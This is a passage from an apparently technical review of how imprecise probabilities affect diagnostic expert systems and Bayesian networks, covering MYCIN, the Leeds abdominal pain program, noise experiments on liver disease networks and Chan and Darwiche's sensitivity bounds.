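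The 1979 experiment is some evidence against Yu, because it used meningitis cases and the therapy did not change until the scale had only four intervals. But his small factors may explain what happened on the coarsest scale, which had two intervals. On that scale, every factor below 0.25 becomes 0, so the weak evidence that Yu wanted to accumulate disappears. A factor of 0.8, one of the two most common values in MYCIN's rules, becomes 1, which means certainty.

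### A different way of combining evidence

MYCIN's designers made only one major change to the certainty factor model, which was to replace the combining function. The original function totaled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted one total from the other. Suppose eight or nine rules support a conclusion with factors between 0.4 and 0.8, giving a total of about 0.999, and a single rule opposes it with a factor of −0.8. The result is 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199, just below the cutoff, so the one opposing rule cancels all the supporting evidence. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that this occasionally led MYCIN to incorrect conclusions.

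From about 1977, a project member called Bill van Melle's new function applied whenever X and Y had opposite signs:

(X + Y) / (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|).

The same evidence now gives 0.199 / 0.2, or just over 0.99, so a conclusion that MYCIN would have ignored is now almost certain. The new function makes much less difference when the evidence is more evenly balanced. For example, 0.55 against −0.5 gives 0.1, compared with 0.05 under the old function.

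The change also affected how much the result depended on the factors' values. Under the old function, weakening the opposing rule from −0.8 to −0.75 raises the result from 0.199 to 0.249, enough to cross the cutoff. Under the new one, the result is above 0.99 with either value. Clancey and Cooper used the new function and did not repeat the experiment with the old one, so the stability they found may be partly due to the new function.

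A better function does not help if the rules overlap. Clancey invented three rules to illustrate this in a 1976 memo, using the decision whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast with a 20% chance of rain supports rain with a factor of 0.1, and a cloudy sky supports it with another 0.1. Summer counts against rain with a factor of −0.9. For a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the old function gives −0.71. Clancey would have said +0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain are stronger evidence of rain in summer, when both are unusual. The new function gives −0.88, even further from his answer. He had thought each factor reasonable on its own, but he had wrongly treated the three pieces of evidence as independent.

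MYCIN's factors were also hard to check against patient data because they mixed the strength of the evidence with other considerations. *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that can infect burns, got extra weight in the rules because its infections are often fatal and it resists most common antibiotics. A factor of 0.2 could mean that the evidence made a conclusion somewhat more probable or that the specialist was unsure of the rule, so no survey of patients could show that the number was wrong. The Leeds program used ordinary probabilities, which could be estimated from such a survey.

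### Estimates in place of patient records

The Leeds program diagnosed patients who came to hospital with sudden abdominal pain. A doctor recorded the medical history and examination results, and the program used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probabilities of seven conditions, including pain with no specific cause. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, Hasman explains that this was a good subject for an experiment because there were few possible diagnoses and surgeons usually found the right one when they operated. The Leeds group, led by Tim de Dombal, had also left out any symptom or sign that different doctors interpreted very differently.

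In *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues (1972) tested the program, with probabilities taken from patients' records, on 304 patients as they arrived. It was right for 91.8% of them, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

Collecting the records took a lot of work, and some researchers thought it unnecessary. In *Subjective probabilities in medical diagnosis*, Gustafson, Edwards and colleagues (1969) blamed the shortage of usable data for diagnostic programs' small effect on medical practice. They proposed asking physicians to estimate the probabilities instead, provided that researchers obtained the estimates properly.

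Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) tested this idea in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*. They ran two versions of the Leeds program on the same 472 patients, again as the patients arrived. One version used data from 600 earlier patients, and the other used probabilities estimated by six clinicians. The method of calculation was also the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the probabilities.

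The estimates made the program significantly less accurate, and it often did worse than a doctor working without a computer, especially on the less common disorders. According to Hasman, the group concluded that large surveys of real patients were still necessary.

This result is stronger evidence about accuracy than MYCIN's, because Leaper and colleagues could compare each answer with the patient's actual diagnosis. However, they tested six clinicians' estimates in one setting. Gustafson and colleagues could argue that better questioning would have produced better estimates, and the experiment cannot rule that out.

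### Why biased estimates do more harm than rounding

Rounding errors have a known maximum size and usually go up about as often as down, whereas errors in people's estimates have no such limit and can be mostly too high or mostly too low.

The difference is easiest to see in log-odds. Szolovits's *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics* describes the simplest form of Bayesian diagnosis, which assumes that the patient has exactly one disease and, like the brain tumour example, that the findings are independent once the disease is known. Each finding then adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log-odds, so any errors in those logarithms also add up.

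Suppose a patient has ten findings, each with an error of 0.1 in base-10 log-odds, so that every likelihood ratio is wrong by a factor of about 1.26. If the errors go in random directions, they partly cancel. Their typical total is 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32, which makes the final odds wrong by a factor of about two. If they all go in the same direction, the total is 1 and the odds are wrong by a factor of ten. For a disease whose correct probability is 20%, random errors would typically give about 11% or 34%, while errors in the same direction would give about 2% or 71%.

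If clinicians overstate how often a symptom occurs by the same factor for every disease, the error cancels in Bayes' theorem, because only the comparison between diseases matters. Biases that favour some diseases over others distort the diagnosis. For example, a clinician who has seen few cases of a rare disease may rely on the textbook description and say that 90% of patients have a certain symptom, when records would show 60%. The program then expects 10% of patients with the disease to lack the symptom, instead of 40%. When a patient lacks it, the program understates the odds of the disease by a factor of four, or by a factor of 16 if the same thing happens with a second symptom. Errors like these would explain why the estimates did worst on the less common disorders, though Leaper and colleagues' comparison does not prove that this was the cause. The clinicians' errors could also have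 been random but large, and researchers later studied random errors separately in networks for diagnosing liver disease.

Other evidence suggests that doctors' estimates tend to err in one direction. *Estimating disease likelihood*, a 2004 editorial, discusses a survey in which Attia and colleagues asked doctors in Australia and Britain to judge the chance of angina, a blood clot in the leg and a future stroke in three imaginary patients. Most of the doctors overestimated the risk. The survey supports the explanation only indirectly, because the doctors judged whole cases, whereas the Leeds program needed the frequency of each symptom in each disease. Haug, Clayton and colleagues (1989) studied the kind of number that a diagnostic program uses. When they replaced the experts' estimates in another Bayesian system with statistics from a clinical database, they had to change the probabilities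 substantially.

Records can be biased too if they come from a different group of patients. Hasman reports that when other hospitals adopted the Leeds program, each had its own pattern of referrals, which changed how common each disease was among its patients. Doctors also used the same medical terms in different ways, so a symptom recorded in one hospital might not match the probability collected in another. If a disease is half as common at the new hospital, the program's prior odds for that disease are about twice what they should be for every patient, and the error does not average out over many patients.

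Results outside Leeds were mixed. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) found that, among 16,737 patients at eight centres, the accuracy of doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3% after the centres installed the program. Some of that gain may have come from the structured form on which doctors recorded their findings, which Hasman notes seemed to improve their diagnoses on its own. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) measured the accuracy of a program for abdominal pain itself, in 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the doctors in 65%. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' theorem were not useful for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. His figures do not separate the effects of unsuitable probabilities, different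 patients and different ways of recording symptoms, but they show that the 91.8% accuracy at Leeds did not predict how well such a program would do elsewhere.

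## Adding random noise to diagnostic networks

A Bayesian network for a real medical problem may need thousands of probabilities, and most of them will be at least slightly wrong. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, added large random errors to the probabilities in networks that diagnose liver and bile disease. The average probability the networks gave to the correct diagnosis fell only modestly, and many people who build Bayesian networks still believe that rough numbers are good enough. Later researchers counted correct diagnoses instead of averaging probabilities, and found that small errors do little harm but accuracy falls as the errors grow.

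### How to add the noise

The obvious method is to add a random amount to each probability, but this can produce impossible values. Adding 0.3 to 0.8, for example, gives 1.1. It also ignores the fact that the same error matters more near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, a paper they first presented in 1996, avoid both problems by adding the noise to the log-odds:

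1. Convert the probability p to base-10 log-odds, log₁₀[p/(1 − p)].
2. Add a random number from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Convert the result back to a probability.
4. Do the same for every other probability of the kind under test, drawing a new random number each time. Then run the same patient cases through the altered network and compare its answers with the truth.

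About two-thirds of the random numbers lie between −σ and +σ. A probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 and log-odds of 0.602. If σ is 1 and the random number is +1, the log-odds become 1.602, the odds 40 and the probability 0.976. If it is −1, the odds become 0.4 and the probability 0.29.

| σ | Odds multiplied or divided by | 0.8 after an error of −σ | 0.8 after an error of +σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
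| 0.2 | 1.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.976 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.9998 |

Noise of σ = 1 is therefore severe. It moves a probability of 0.8 below 0.5 about 27% of the time. The median of the noisy values is still 0.8, but their mean falls to about 0.68 because there is more room below 0.8 than above it. As σ grows, the noisy values cluster near 0 and 1. For a probability of 0.8, the distribution gains a second peak, near 0, once σ exceeds about 0.9.

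### Links, leaks and the noisy-OR

The networks came from CPCS (Computer-based Patient Case Simulation), a medical knowledge base with five-point ratings of how often each disease causes each finding. Henrion and colleagues converted these ratings into probabilities.

If four diseases can cause a finding such as jaundice, a full table needs the probability of the finding for each of the 16 combinations of diseases that a patient might have. The noisy-OR is a shortcut that needs only five numbers. Four are link probabilities, each the chance that one disease produces the finding. The fifth is the leak probability, the chance that the finding appears for some reason outside the network.

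The noisy-OR assumes that the causes act independently. The finding is then absent only if the leak and every disease that the patient has all fail to produce it, so

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − link₁) × (1 − link₂) × …,

with one link for each disease present. Suppose the leak is 0.05 and two diseases have links of 0.8 and 0.4. The finding appears in 5% of patients with neither disease, 81% of those with only the first, 43% of those with only the second, and 89% of those with both.

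The networks also need a prior probability for each disease, which is how common it is before the doctor knows anything about the patient.

### The liver and bile experiment

The full CPCS network had 365 nodes (variables), too many for the available methods of calculation, so Henrion and colleagues took three smaller networks from it. These had two, three and four diseases, and 42, 146 and 245 nodes respectively.

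They had too few real patients for the experiment, so they used the full network to generate artificial ones. They revealed each patient's findings in five phases, from the symptoms a patient would mention first to the results of biopsies. Without noise, the average probability given to the true diagnosis in the first phase was as low as 0.22, for the three-disease network. By the fifth phase it was 0.978 across the three networks.

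They then applied noise of σ = 1, 2 and 3 to the links alone, the leaks alone and the priors alone, making ten noisy versions of each network for each combination. This produced 270 noisy versions of the three networks, and running the cases through these and the three originals took 291,200 runs. The score was the average probability given to the truth, meaning the probability of a disease if the patient had it and of its absence if not.

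More noise always lowered the score, but by surprisingly little for errors of this size. Noise in the links lowered it most, although noise in the leaks and priors also lowered it sharply at σ = 3. In other tests, Pradhan and colleagues changed how they converted the ratings into probabilities, and performance again fell only modestly. Reducing the four grades of each disease and finding (absent, mild, moderate and severe) to absent and present made no significant difference.

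The overall score combines two kinds of mistake, missed diseases and false alarms. Without noise, the networks gave an average probability of 0.73 to diseases that were present and 0.97 to the absence of the other diseases. Noise in the links significantly lowered the first figure, which means the networks missed more diseases, but had no detectable effect on the second. Noise in the leaks lowered the second figure, which means more false alarms, but had no detectable effect on the first at σ = 1 or 2.

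Henrion and colleagues explain this by how much a finding adds to the log-odds of a disease, which is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. For a finding that is present, this is

log₁₀[(leak + link × (1 − leak)) / leak],

and for one that is absent it is log₁₀(1 − link). With a leak of 0.05 and a link of 0.8, a present finding adds 1.21 and an absent one subtracts 0.70. An error of +1 in the link's log-odds raises the 1.21 to 1.29, but an error of −1 lowers it to 0.81, so the average falls to 1.05. The same two errors increase the average amount that an absent finding subtracts, from 0.70 to 0.88. Both changes count against the disease. Errors of +1 and −1 in the leak instead raise the average for a present finding, from 1.21 to 1.29, which favours the disease.

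This explanation works best for strong links. If the link is only 0.05, errors of +1 and −1 raise the average for a present finding from 0.29 to 0.46. The networks' tendency to miss diseases suggests that the strong links mattered more.

### Why the score barely moved

Part of the stability comes from the score itself. Henrion and colleagues illustrate this with a group of patients who all have the same findings, 70% of whom have a certain disease. System A gives every patient a probability of 0.7, so its score is

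0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

(The printed total of 0.56 is an addition error that does not affect the argument.) System B is very noisy. It gives half of the patients, chosen at random, a probability of 1 and the other half 0.4. It scores 0.7 on the first half and 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 on the second, for an average of 0.58 again. Any noise that leaves the average answer at 0.7 gives the same score.

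They conclude that such noise should not concern anyone averaging over many cases, but it can make decisions worse even on average. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose probability is above 0.5. With system A, the doctor treats everyone and is right for 70% of them. With system B, the doctor treats only half of the patients and is right for 70% of those but only 30% of the rest, or 50% overall. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 or 0), also worsens, rising from 0.21 for A to 0.30 for B.

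Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, the average probability, is not a proper scoring rule. A proper rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. A system that gave all these patients a probability of 1 would score 0.7 and beat the accurate system A. Henrion and colleagues also argue that if noise does not harm the diagnosis, it should not harm the decision. Systems A and B are a counterexample when the average probability is the measure of diagnosis.

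The averaging argument is only a partial explanation, because log-odds noise is not symmetrical in probability and so shifts the average. Henrion and colleagues therefore calculated the effect of applying such noise directly to a network's final answer. The expected error in the score was zero for an answer of 0.5 and close to zero for answers near 0 or 1. It was largest in between, reaching about 0.021 for answers of roughly 0.25 and 0.75 when σ = 0.3.

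Individual answers near 0 and 1 are stable under noise, but answers near 0.5 are stable only on average. Noise of σ = 0.3 typically doubles or halves the odds. This changes an answer of 0.98 to 0.990 or 0.961, which would rarely change what a doctor does. It changes an answer of 0.5 to 0.67 or 0.33, two errors that cancel when averaged. Noise therefore matters least when a network has plenty of strong evidence, as these did by the fifth phase, and more when a doctor has only the first few symptoms.

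The errors were also independent, so they could partly cancel, unlike the biased estimates that may have harmed the Leeds program. Henrion and colleagues did not test biased errors but suggested doing so.

### Predictions may be more sensitive

Henrion and colleagues warn that their results apply to diagnosis and that predictive models may be more sensitive. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that a diagnosis draws on many observations of the same patient, so strong evidence from some findings can outweigh an error in another. A prediction starts from causes and estimates effects that nobody has observed yet, so there may be nothing to correct a wrong number.

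The running example is a prediction. If the two step probabilities and the share of attempts that the safeguard misses each had noise of σ = 0.3, the estimated risk would typically be wrong by a factor of almost three, and the organisation's limit is only twice its estimate. Most risk models have this form, so the liver and bile experiment is weak evidence that rough numbers are good enough for them.

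They add that their networks, like most large ones of the time, used the noisy-OR or the noisy-MAX, which extends it to variables with several grades. They say networks with other kinds of table might behave differently. Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, in *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, also call the structure of the three networks relatively simple, and report that later studies of real networks found answers that were very sensitive to individual probabilities.

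### Aircraft faults

In *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, Kipersztok and Wang (2001) added random noise to three networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems. Their preliminary results showed that some of the networks were more sensitive than people had believed.

One of their two objections to the earlier method was that comparisons of sensitivity may be valid only while the noisy values form a single peak. Values that pile up near 0 and 1 no longer represent somebody's imprecise estimate of 0.8. By this criterion, all three noise levels in the liver and bile experiment are too high for a probability of 0.8. The experiment's result is no less surprising, since smaller errors should do less harm, but its comparisons between links, leaks and priors are harder to interpret.

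The other objection was to the average probability, which can mislead when the true value is close to 0 or 1 and the noise is lopsided. Kipersztok and Wang proposed checking whether the most probable causes stay in the same order, using a cautious lower bound instead of an average. Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Building Bayesian Networks* (2004), used 100 noisy runs to track the ranks of the five parts most likely to have failed. If the ranks change, a mechanic who inspects parts in order of probability can end up removing a working part first, even if the probabilities have barely changed.

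### Hepar II and seven other medical models

The most direct test of the 1996 conclusion used Hepar II, a network for diagnosing 11 liver diseases from 61 findings. *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (Oniśko and Druzdzel, 2024) reports that the network's structure took about 50 hours of interviews with three medical experts, and that its 2,139 probabilities came from the records of 699 patients at a clinic in Warsaw. The researchers could therefore compare the network's answers with real diagnoses.

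Oniśko and Druzdzel first repeated the earlier measurement, with σ from 0 to 3. The average probability given to the true disease rose with noise rather than falling. They think this is because each disease is rare, and symmetrical log-odds noise usually increases small probabilities on average. For example, errors of +1 and −1 turn a probability of 0.05 into 0.34 and 0.005, which average 0.17. A network that overstates the probability of every disease will also give a higher probability to the one the patient has.

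They then looked at a few individual patients. As the noise increased, the order of the 11 diseases by probability changed, and sometimes a different disease became the most probable. This supported Coupé and van der Gaag's objection that the average hides what happens to each patient. It also showed why the probability of the correct disease is not enough to tell whether the network ranks that disease first. A disease with a probability of 0.4 ranks first if the next most probable has 0.2, but not if another disease has 0.5.

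Oniśko and Druzdzel therefore measured accuracy, the percentage of patients for whom the network's most probable diagnosis was correct. They also tested seven models they had built from public medical data, on subjects such as breast cancer, hepatitis and fetal heart monitoring. The models had between 8 and 23 variables, and their data sets had between 120 and 2,126 records. To diagnose each patient, they learned the probabilities from all the other patients and then added noise. When a variable had more than two possible values, they rescaled the noisy probabilities to add up to 1.

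Accuracy fell as the noise increased in all eight models, but noise below about σ = 0.2 had little effect. The best evidence for this threshold is an earlier paper, Oniśko and Druzdzel's *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, which tested Hepar II in steps of 0.1 and found that it lost very little accuracy below about 0.2. The 2024 comparison increased σ in steps of 0.5, which is too coarse to locate a threshold of 0.2.

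Noise of σ = 0.2 typically multiplies or divides the odds by 1.58, so a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.72 or 0.86, and 0.01 becomes 0.006 or 0.016. People's estimates are often further off than that. In the experiment with engineers and lawyers, the median estimate was wrong by 0.37 in log-odds.

The two papers describe much the same pattern in opposite terms. The earlier paper suggests that Bayesian networks may be less sensitive to the quality of their numbers than people had believed, while the 2024 paper suggests they may be more sensitive.

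Oniśko and Druzdzel attribute the difference from the 1996 result mainly to how performance was measured and less to the networks, although the networks did differ. Every table in CPCS was a noisy-OR, but only about half of the nodes in Hepar II could be approximated by a noisy-MAX, and the seven models learned from public data contained no noisy-ORs. Nobody has separated the two explanations by measuring accuracy in the original CPCS networks.

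### Overconfident and underconfident errors

Experts are often overconfident, so their errors are not purely random. Druzdzel and Oniśko (2008), in *The Impact of Overconfidence Bias on Practical Accuracy of Bayesian Network Models*, simulated overconfidence by making the probabilities in Hepar II more extreme. This reduced accuracy less than random noise or underconfidence did, especially when the noise was very large. The 2024 study also found that overconfidence was the least harmful of the three and underconfidence the most harmful in all its models.

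The researchers imitated overconfidence by reducing the smallest probability in each set by a random amount on the log-odds scale and adding the probability they removed to the largest. They imitated underconfidence by reducing the largest probability and adding the difference to the smallest.

These two changes differ in size even when σ is the same. Suppose a test has three possible results with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the random error is 0.5. The overconfident version is 0.914, 0.08 and 0.006, which moves only 0.014 from one result to another. The underconfident version is 0.74, 0.08 and 0.18, which moves 0.16, more than ten times as much, and makes the rarest result the second most likely. An overconfident error can never move more than the smallest probability. Overconfidence therefore seems safe partly because the procedure limits how much it can change the probabilities.

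The procedure also assumes that experts are right about which result is most likely and only too sure of it, but real experts can be confident and wrong. Measuring accuracy can also hide overconfidence, because a diagnosis counts as correct whether the network gives it a probability of 0.6 or 0.999. In a risk model, this overconfidence could be serious. If the organisation in the running example believed that its safeguard stopped 99.5% of attempts when it really stopped 95%, it would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

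### Rounding instead of noise

Oniśko and Druzdzel also rounded the probabilities, following the MYCIN experiment. In *Impact of precision of Bayesian networks parameters on accuracy* (Oniśko and Druzdzel, 2013), they asked how precise a medical network's numbers need to be and found that rounding had very little effect on accuracy. Detailed results for Hepar II in their earlier paper show that the effect of rounding depends on what happens to the smallest probabilities.

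With ten intervals, each probability becomes a multiple of 0.1, and with one interval it becomes 0 or 1. The researchers tested plain rounding and a version that replaced every zero created by rounding with a very small number, such as 0.001.

| Number of intervals | Share of probabilities equal to 0 after plain rounding | Accuracy with plain rounding | Accuracy with zeros replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
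| 100 | 5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 10 | 19% | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 5 | 28% | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 35% | 23.0% | 56.9% |
| 3 | 41% | 13.6% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 49% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 68% | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Simply rounding the probabilities to multiples of 0.1 halved the accuracy, because it turned small probabilities into zeros. If the network gives a symptom a probability of 0 in patients with a certain disease, it rules out that disease for any patient with the symptom, regardless of other evidence. (A certainty factor of 0 in MYCIN did not have this effect, because it meant only that a rule provided no evidence.) Replacing the zeros with 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01 restored nearly all the accuracy, and it hardly mattered which value was used.

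Even with the zeros replaced, very coarse rounding made Hepar II less accurate. With one interval, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 47.9%, which means about 81 more wrong diagnoses among the 699 patients, though Oniśko and Druzdzel say that such rounding barely affected the model. Rounding to multiples of 0.1 added only about nine wrong diagnoses.

The good result with ten intervals agrees with the noise experiments. For probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, rounding to the nearest tenth changes the log-odds by less than 0.13, which is within the range where noise did little harm. Using one interval changes probabilities much more, for example from 0.8 to 0.999. But like the overconfident errors, it usually makes likely results more likely and unlikely ones less likely, whereas large random noise often makes likely results unlikely and unlikely ones likely.

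### Which probabilities matter most

Adding noise to every probability at once doesn't show which ones deserve more work, so in the 2024 study Oniśko and Druzdzel added noise to one part of Hepar II at a time. Errors in the probabilities for laboratory tests reduced accuracy most, and errors in the probabilities of the diseases were also important. Errors in the probabilities for medical history and physical examination mattered less. The differences were fairly small, but they make sense because laboratory tests usually provide the strongest evidence.

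In four of the other models, they compared noise in variables close to the diagnosis with noise in those further away. The close ones form the diagnosis's Markov blanket, which consists of the variables with arrows into it, the variables it has arrows to, and any other variables with arrows to those. If a doctor knows the value of every variable in the blanket, nothing outside it can change the diagnosis. Noise inside the blanket usually did more harm than noise outside. One exception was a model of heart scans whose blanket contained only 3 of its 23 variables, so noise inside it affected very few numbers.

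Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues encountered the same limitation when they added noise to all 13 probabilities in the small brain tumour network. They recorded the chance of a tumour in a patient who has raised calcium but is not in a coma, which is 12.5% at the nominal values. The results spread much further above this value than below it, so some combination of errors could make a tumour considerably more likely than 12.5%, but the experiment did not reveal which combination.

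## Calculating exactly how one probability affects a Bayesian network's answer

To find out how much a single number matters, an analyst can calculate a network's answer as a function of one table entry. Van der Gaag and colleagues did this for the brain tumour network and the patient who has raised calcium but is not in a coma. They varied x, the probability that a patient with raised calcium and no tumour falls into a coma. With the other entries at their nominal values,

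P(tumour | raised calcium, no coma) = 0.008 / (0.288 − 0.28x).

At the nominal value of 0.8 this gives 12.5%. Lowering x to 0.7 reduces the answer only to 9%, but raising it to 0.9 gives 22%, and to 0.95 gives 36%. If nearly every tumour-free patient with raised calcium falls into a coma, then a patient who hasn't fallen into one probably has a tumour. A curve like this, which gives the network's answer for every value of one entry, is called a sensitivity function.

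### A ratio of two straight lines

Every sensitivity function has the same simple form. The answer P(h | e) equals P(h, e) / P(e), where P(h, e) is the probability that h and e are both true. The numerator and denominator are each sums of terms, and each term is the product of one entry from every variable's table, so the entry under study, t, can appear at most once in each term.

When t changes, the other entries in its distribution must also change so that all the entries still add up to 1. For a yes-or-no variable, the other entry is 1 − t. For a variable with more values, the usual choice is proportional scaling, which keeps the ratios between the other entries fixed. Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, give the example of a distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first entry rises to 0.8, the other two share the remaining 0.2 in the same ratio as before,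 so they become 0.15 and 0.05. In general, if t₀ is the nominal value of t, another entry q becomes q(1 − t)/(1 − t₀).

Each term is therefore a constant, a constant times t, or a constant times (1 − t). Adding them up gives a straight line for P(h, e) and another for P(e), so

P(h | e) = (at + b) / (ct + d),

where a, b, c and d depend on the rest of the network. If there is no evidence, the denominator is 1 and the answer itself is a straight line. Otherwise the curve is usually part of a hyperbola. It never changes direction, so the highest and lowest answers over any range of t are at the ends of the range.

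Multiplying all four constants by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so three evaluations of the network at different values of t are enough to determine the curve. Two are enough if the analyst records P(h, e) and P(e) separately, because each is a linear function of t. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (Kjærulff and van der Gaag, 2000) describes a much faster way to do this for a whole network. The method arranges the variables in a junction tree, a tree of overlapping groups, and passes the evidence through it once inwards and twice outwards. The groups then hold enough information to calculate the constants for every entry, whereas earlier methods needed three full runs for each one.

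### False alarms about a rare event

Suppose an event occurs in 1% of cases. An alarm detects 90% of these events, and it also goes off with probability t when there is no event. After an alarm,

P(event | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99t) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.99t).

| False-positive rate t | Probability of the event | Steepness of the curve | Chan and Darwiche's limit on the steepness |
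|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 24.9 | 25.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 89.3 | 89.4 |

The steepness is the size of the derivative, which many authors call the sensitivity value. It grows rapidly as t approaches 0, because the answer depends on the ratio of true alarms to false ones. Reducing t from 0.01 to 0.001 changes it by less than one percentage point but removes nine-tenths of the false alarms.

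Chan and Darwiche proved that if P is the answer and t belongs to a yes-or-no variable, the steepness can never exceed

P(1 − P) / [t(1 − t)].

This limit becomes very large when t is close to 0 or 1, unless the answer is also close to 0 or 1. An answer is most fragile when it is in the middle of the scale, such as the 48% in the table, and the entry is close to 0 or 1.

Models of rare events contain many extreme probabilities, which are hard to measure. If engineers test the alarm 300 times with no event present and it never goes off, the false-positive rate could be close to zero, but it could also be 1%, since an alarm with that rate would pass such a test about 5% of the time. The probability of an event after an alarm could therefore be anywhere from 48% to nearly 100%, and whoever fills in the table largely decides the answer by writing 0.01 or 0.001. The detection rate matters much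 less, since lowering it from 90% to 80% when t is 0.01 reduces the answer only from 48% to 45%.

### The most that one entry can do

The limit on the steepness describes very small changes. To cover larger ones, Chan and Darwiche moved everything involving P to one side and everything involving t to the other, then integrated. The integral of 1/[p(1 − p)] is the log-odds of p, so for a yes-or-no variable

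|change in the answer's log-odds| ≤ |change in the entry's log-odds|.

In the alarm example, reducing t from 0.05 to 0.01 divides the odds of a false alarm by 5.2. The odds of an event rise from 0.18 to 0.91, a factor of 5.0, which is just within the bound.

The bound holds for any network, so an analyst can use it without running the network again. Chan and Darwiche illustrate this with a network about a fire alarm. Someone reports that people are leaving a building, but there is no smoke, and the network gives a 50% probability that somebody has tampered with the alarm. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 raises this to 65%. The change multiplies the odds of tampering by 1.85, so no other answer's odds can change by more than that factor. The probability of a fire, which was 2.9%, must therefore stay between 1.6% and 5.3%, and running the network gives 2.1%.

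This calculation also helps in choosing between possible corrections. In another case there is smoke but no report of people leaving, and the network gives a 25% probability of fire. Chan and Darwiche thought it should be at least 50%, and their program, SamIam, found five entries that could each achieve this if changed alone.

| Entry | Present value | Value needed | Factor by which its odds change |
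|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.1 |
| Smoke when there is no fire | 0.01 | 0.003 | 3.4 |
| Tampering | 0.02 | 0.80 | about 200 |
| Report when nobody is leaving | 0.01 | 0.776 | about 340 |
| People leaving when there is no alarm | 0.001 | 0.923 | about 12,000 |

Raising the probability of fire from 25% to 50% triples its odds, so any correction to a single entry must change that entry's odds by at least a factor of three. The first two corrections are close to this minimum, and they are the only ones Chan and Darwiche considered sensible.

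The bound partly explains why confident diagnoses survived the noise in the liver and bile networks. An answer of 0.9 is certain to stay between 0.85 and 0.95 if one entry's odds change by less than a factor of 1.59. An answer of 0.6 is certain to stay between 0.55 and 0.65 only if the factor is below 1.23. But these guarantees hold only when a single entry is wrong. If ten entries are each wrong by a factor of 1.5 in odds, the bound allows the answer's odds to be wrong by a factor of almost 58.

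### A distance for many changes

For changes to many entries, Chan and Darwiche developed a measure of how far apart two versions of a network are. For every complete combination of values w, let r(w) be its probability in the new version divided by its probability in the old one. The distance is

D = ln(largest r) − ln(smallest r),

and no answer's odds can change by more than a factor of eᴰ.

If all the changes are in the table of one yes-or-no variable, D equals the largest change in log-odds of any entry in the table, however many entries change. The changes do not add up because each combination of values uses only one row of the table. Changes in different tables can add up, but D is never more than the sum of their separate distances.

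It can be better to change several entries a little than one entry a lot. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2004) describes a woman whose blood test for pregnancy is positive and whose urine test is negative. The network gives a 90% probability that she is pregnant, and its user wants tests reliable enough to raise this to 95%. If the user changes only the blood test's false-positive rate, it must fall from 10% to 5%, which divides its odds by 2.1. The user could instead reduce that rate to 5.8% and the same test's false-negative rate from 30% to 19.1%, which divides the odds of each by only 1.8.

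Changing entries one at a time can also make an important table seem irrelevant. In the fire alarm network, the probability of tampering is 2.87% given smoke and people leaving. No change to a single entry in the alarm's table can reduce this to 1%, but changing all four entries together can.

The distance also gives a reason for proportional scaling. When 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the largest ratio of new to old values is 1.33 and the smallest is 0.5, so no answer's odds can change by more than a factor of 2.67. Taking the extra 0.2 entirely from the second entry would give 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and raise that factor to 4. Leonelli, Görgen and Smith (2015), in *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond*, proved that proportional scaling also minimises the distance for a certain class of changes to several entries. *Lifted Model Construction under Approximate Commutativity*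 (2026) applies the distance to models simplified by treating nearly equal numbers as equal, and proves an error bound that cannot be tightened.

### When the most likely diagnosis changes

A doctor may care less about the exact probability than about which diagnosis is most likely. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2001), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, introduced the admissible deviation, a pair of numbers that give how far an entry can fall or rise before a different outcome becomes the most likely. These are switching values, measured from the nominal value.

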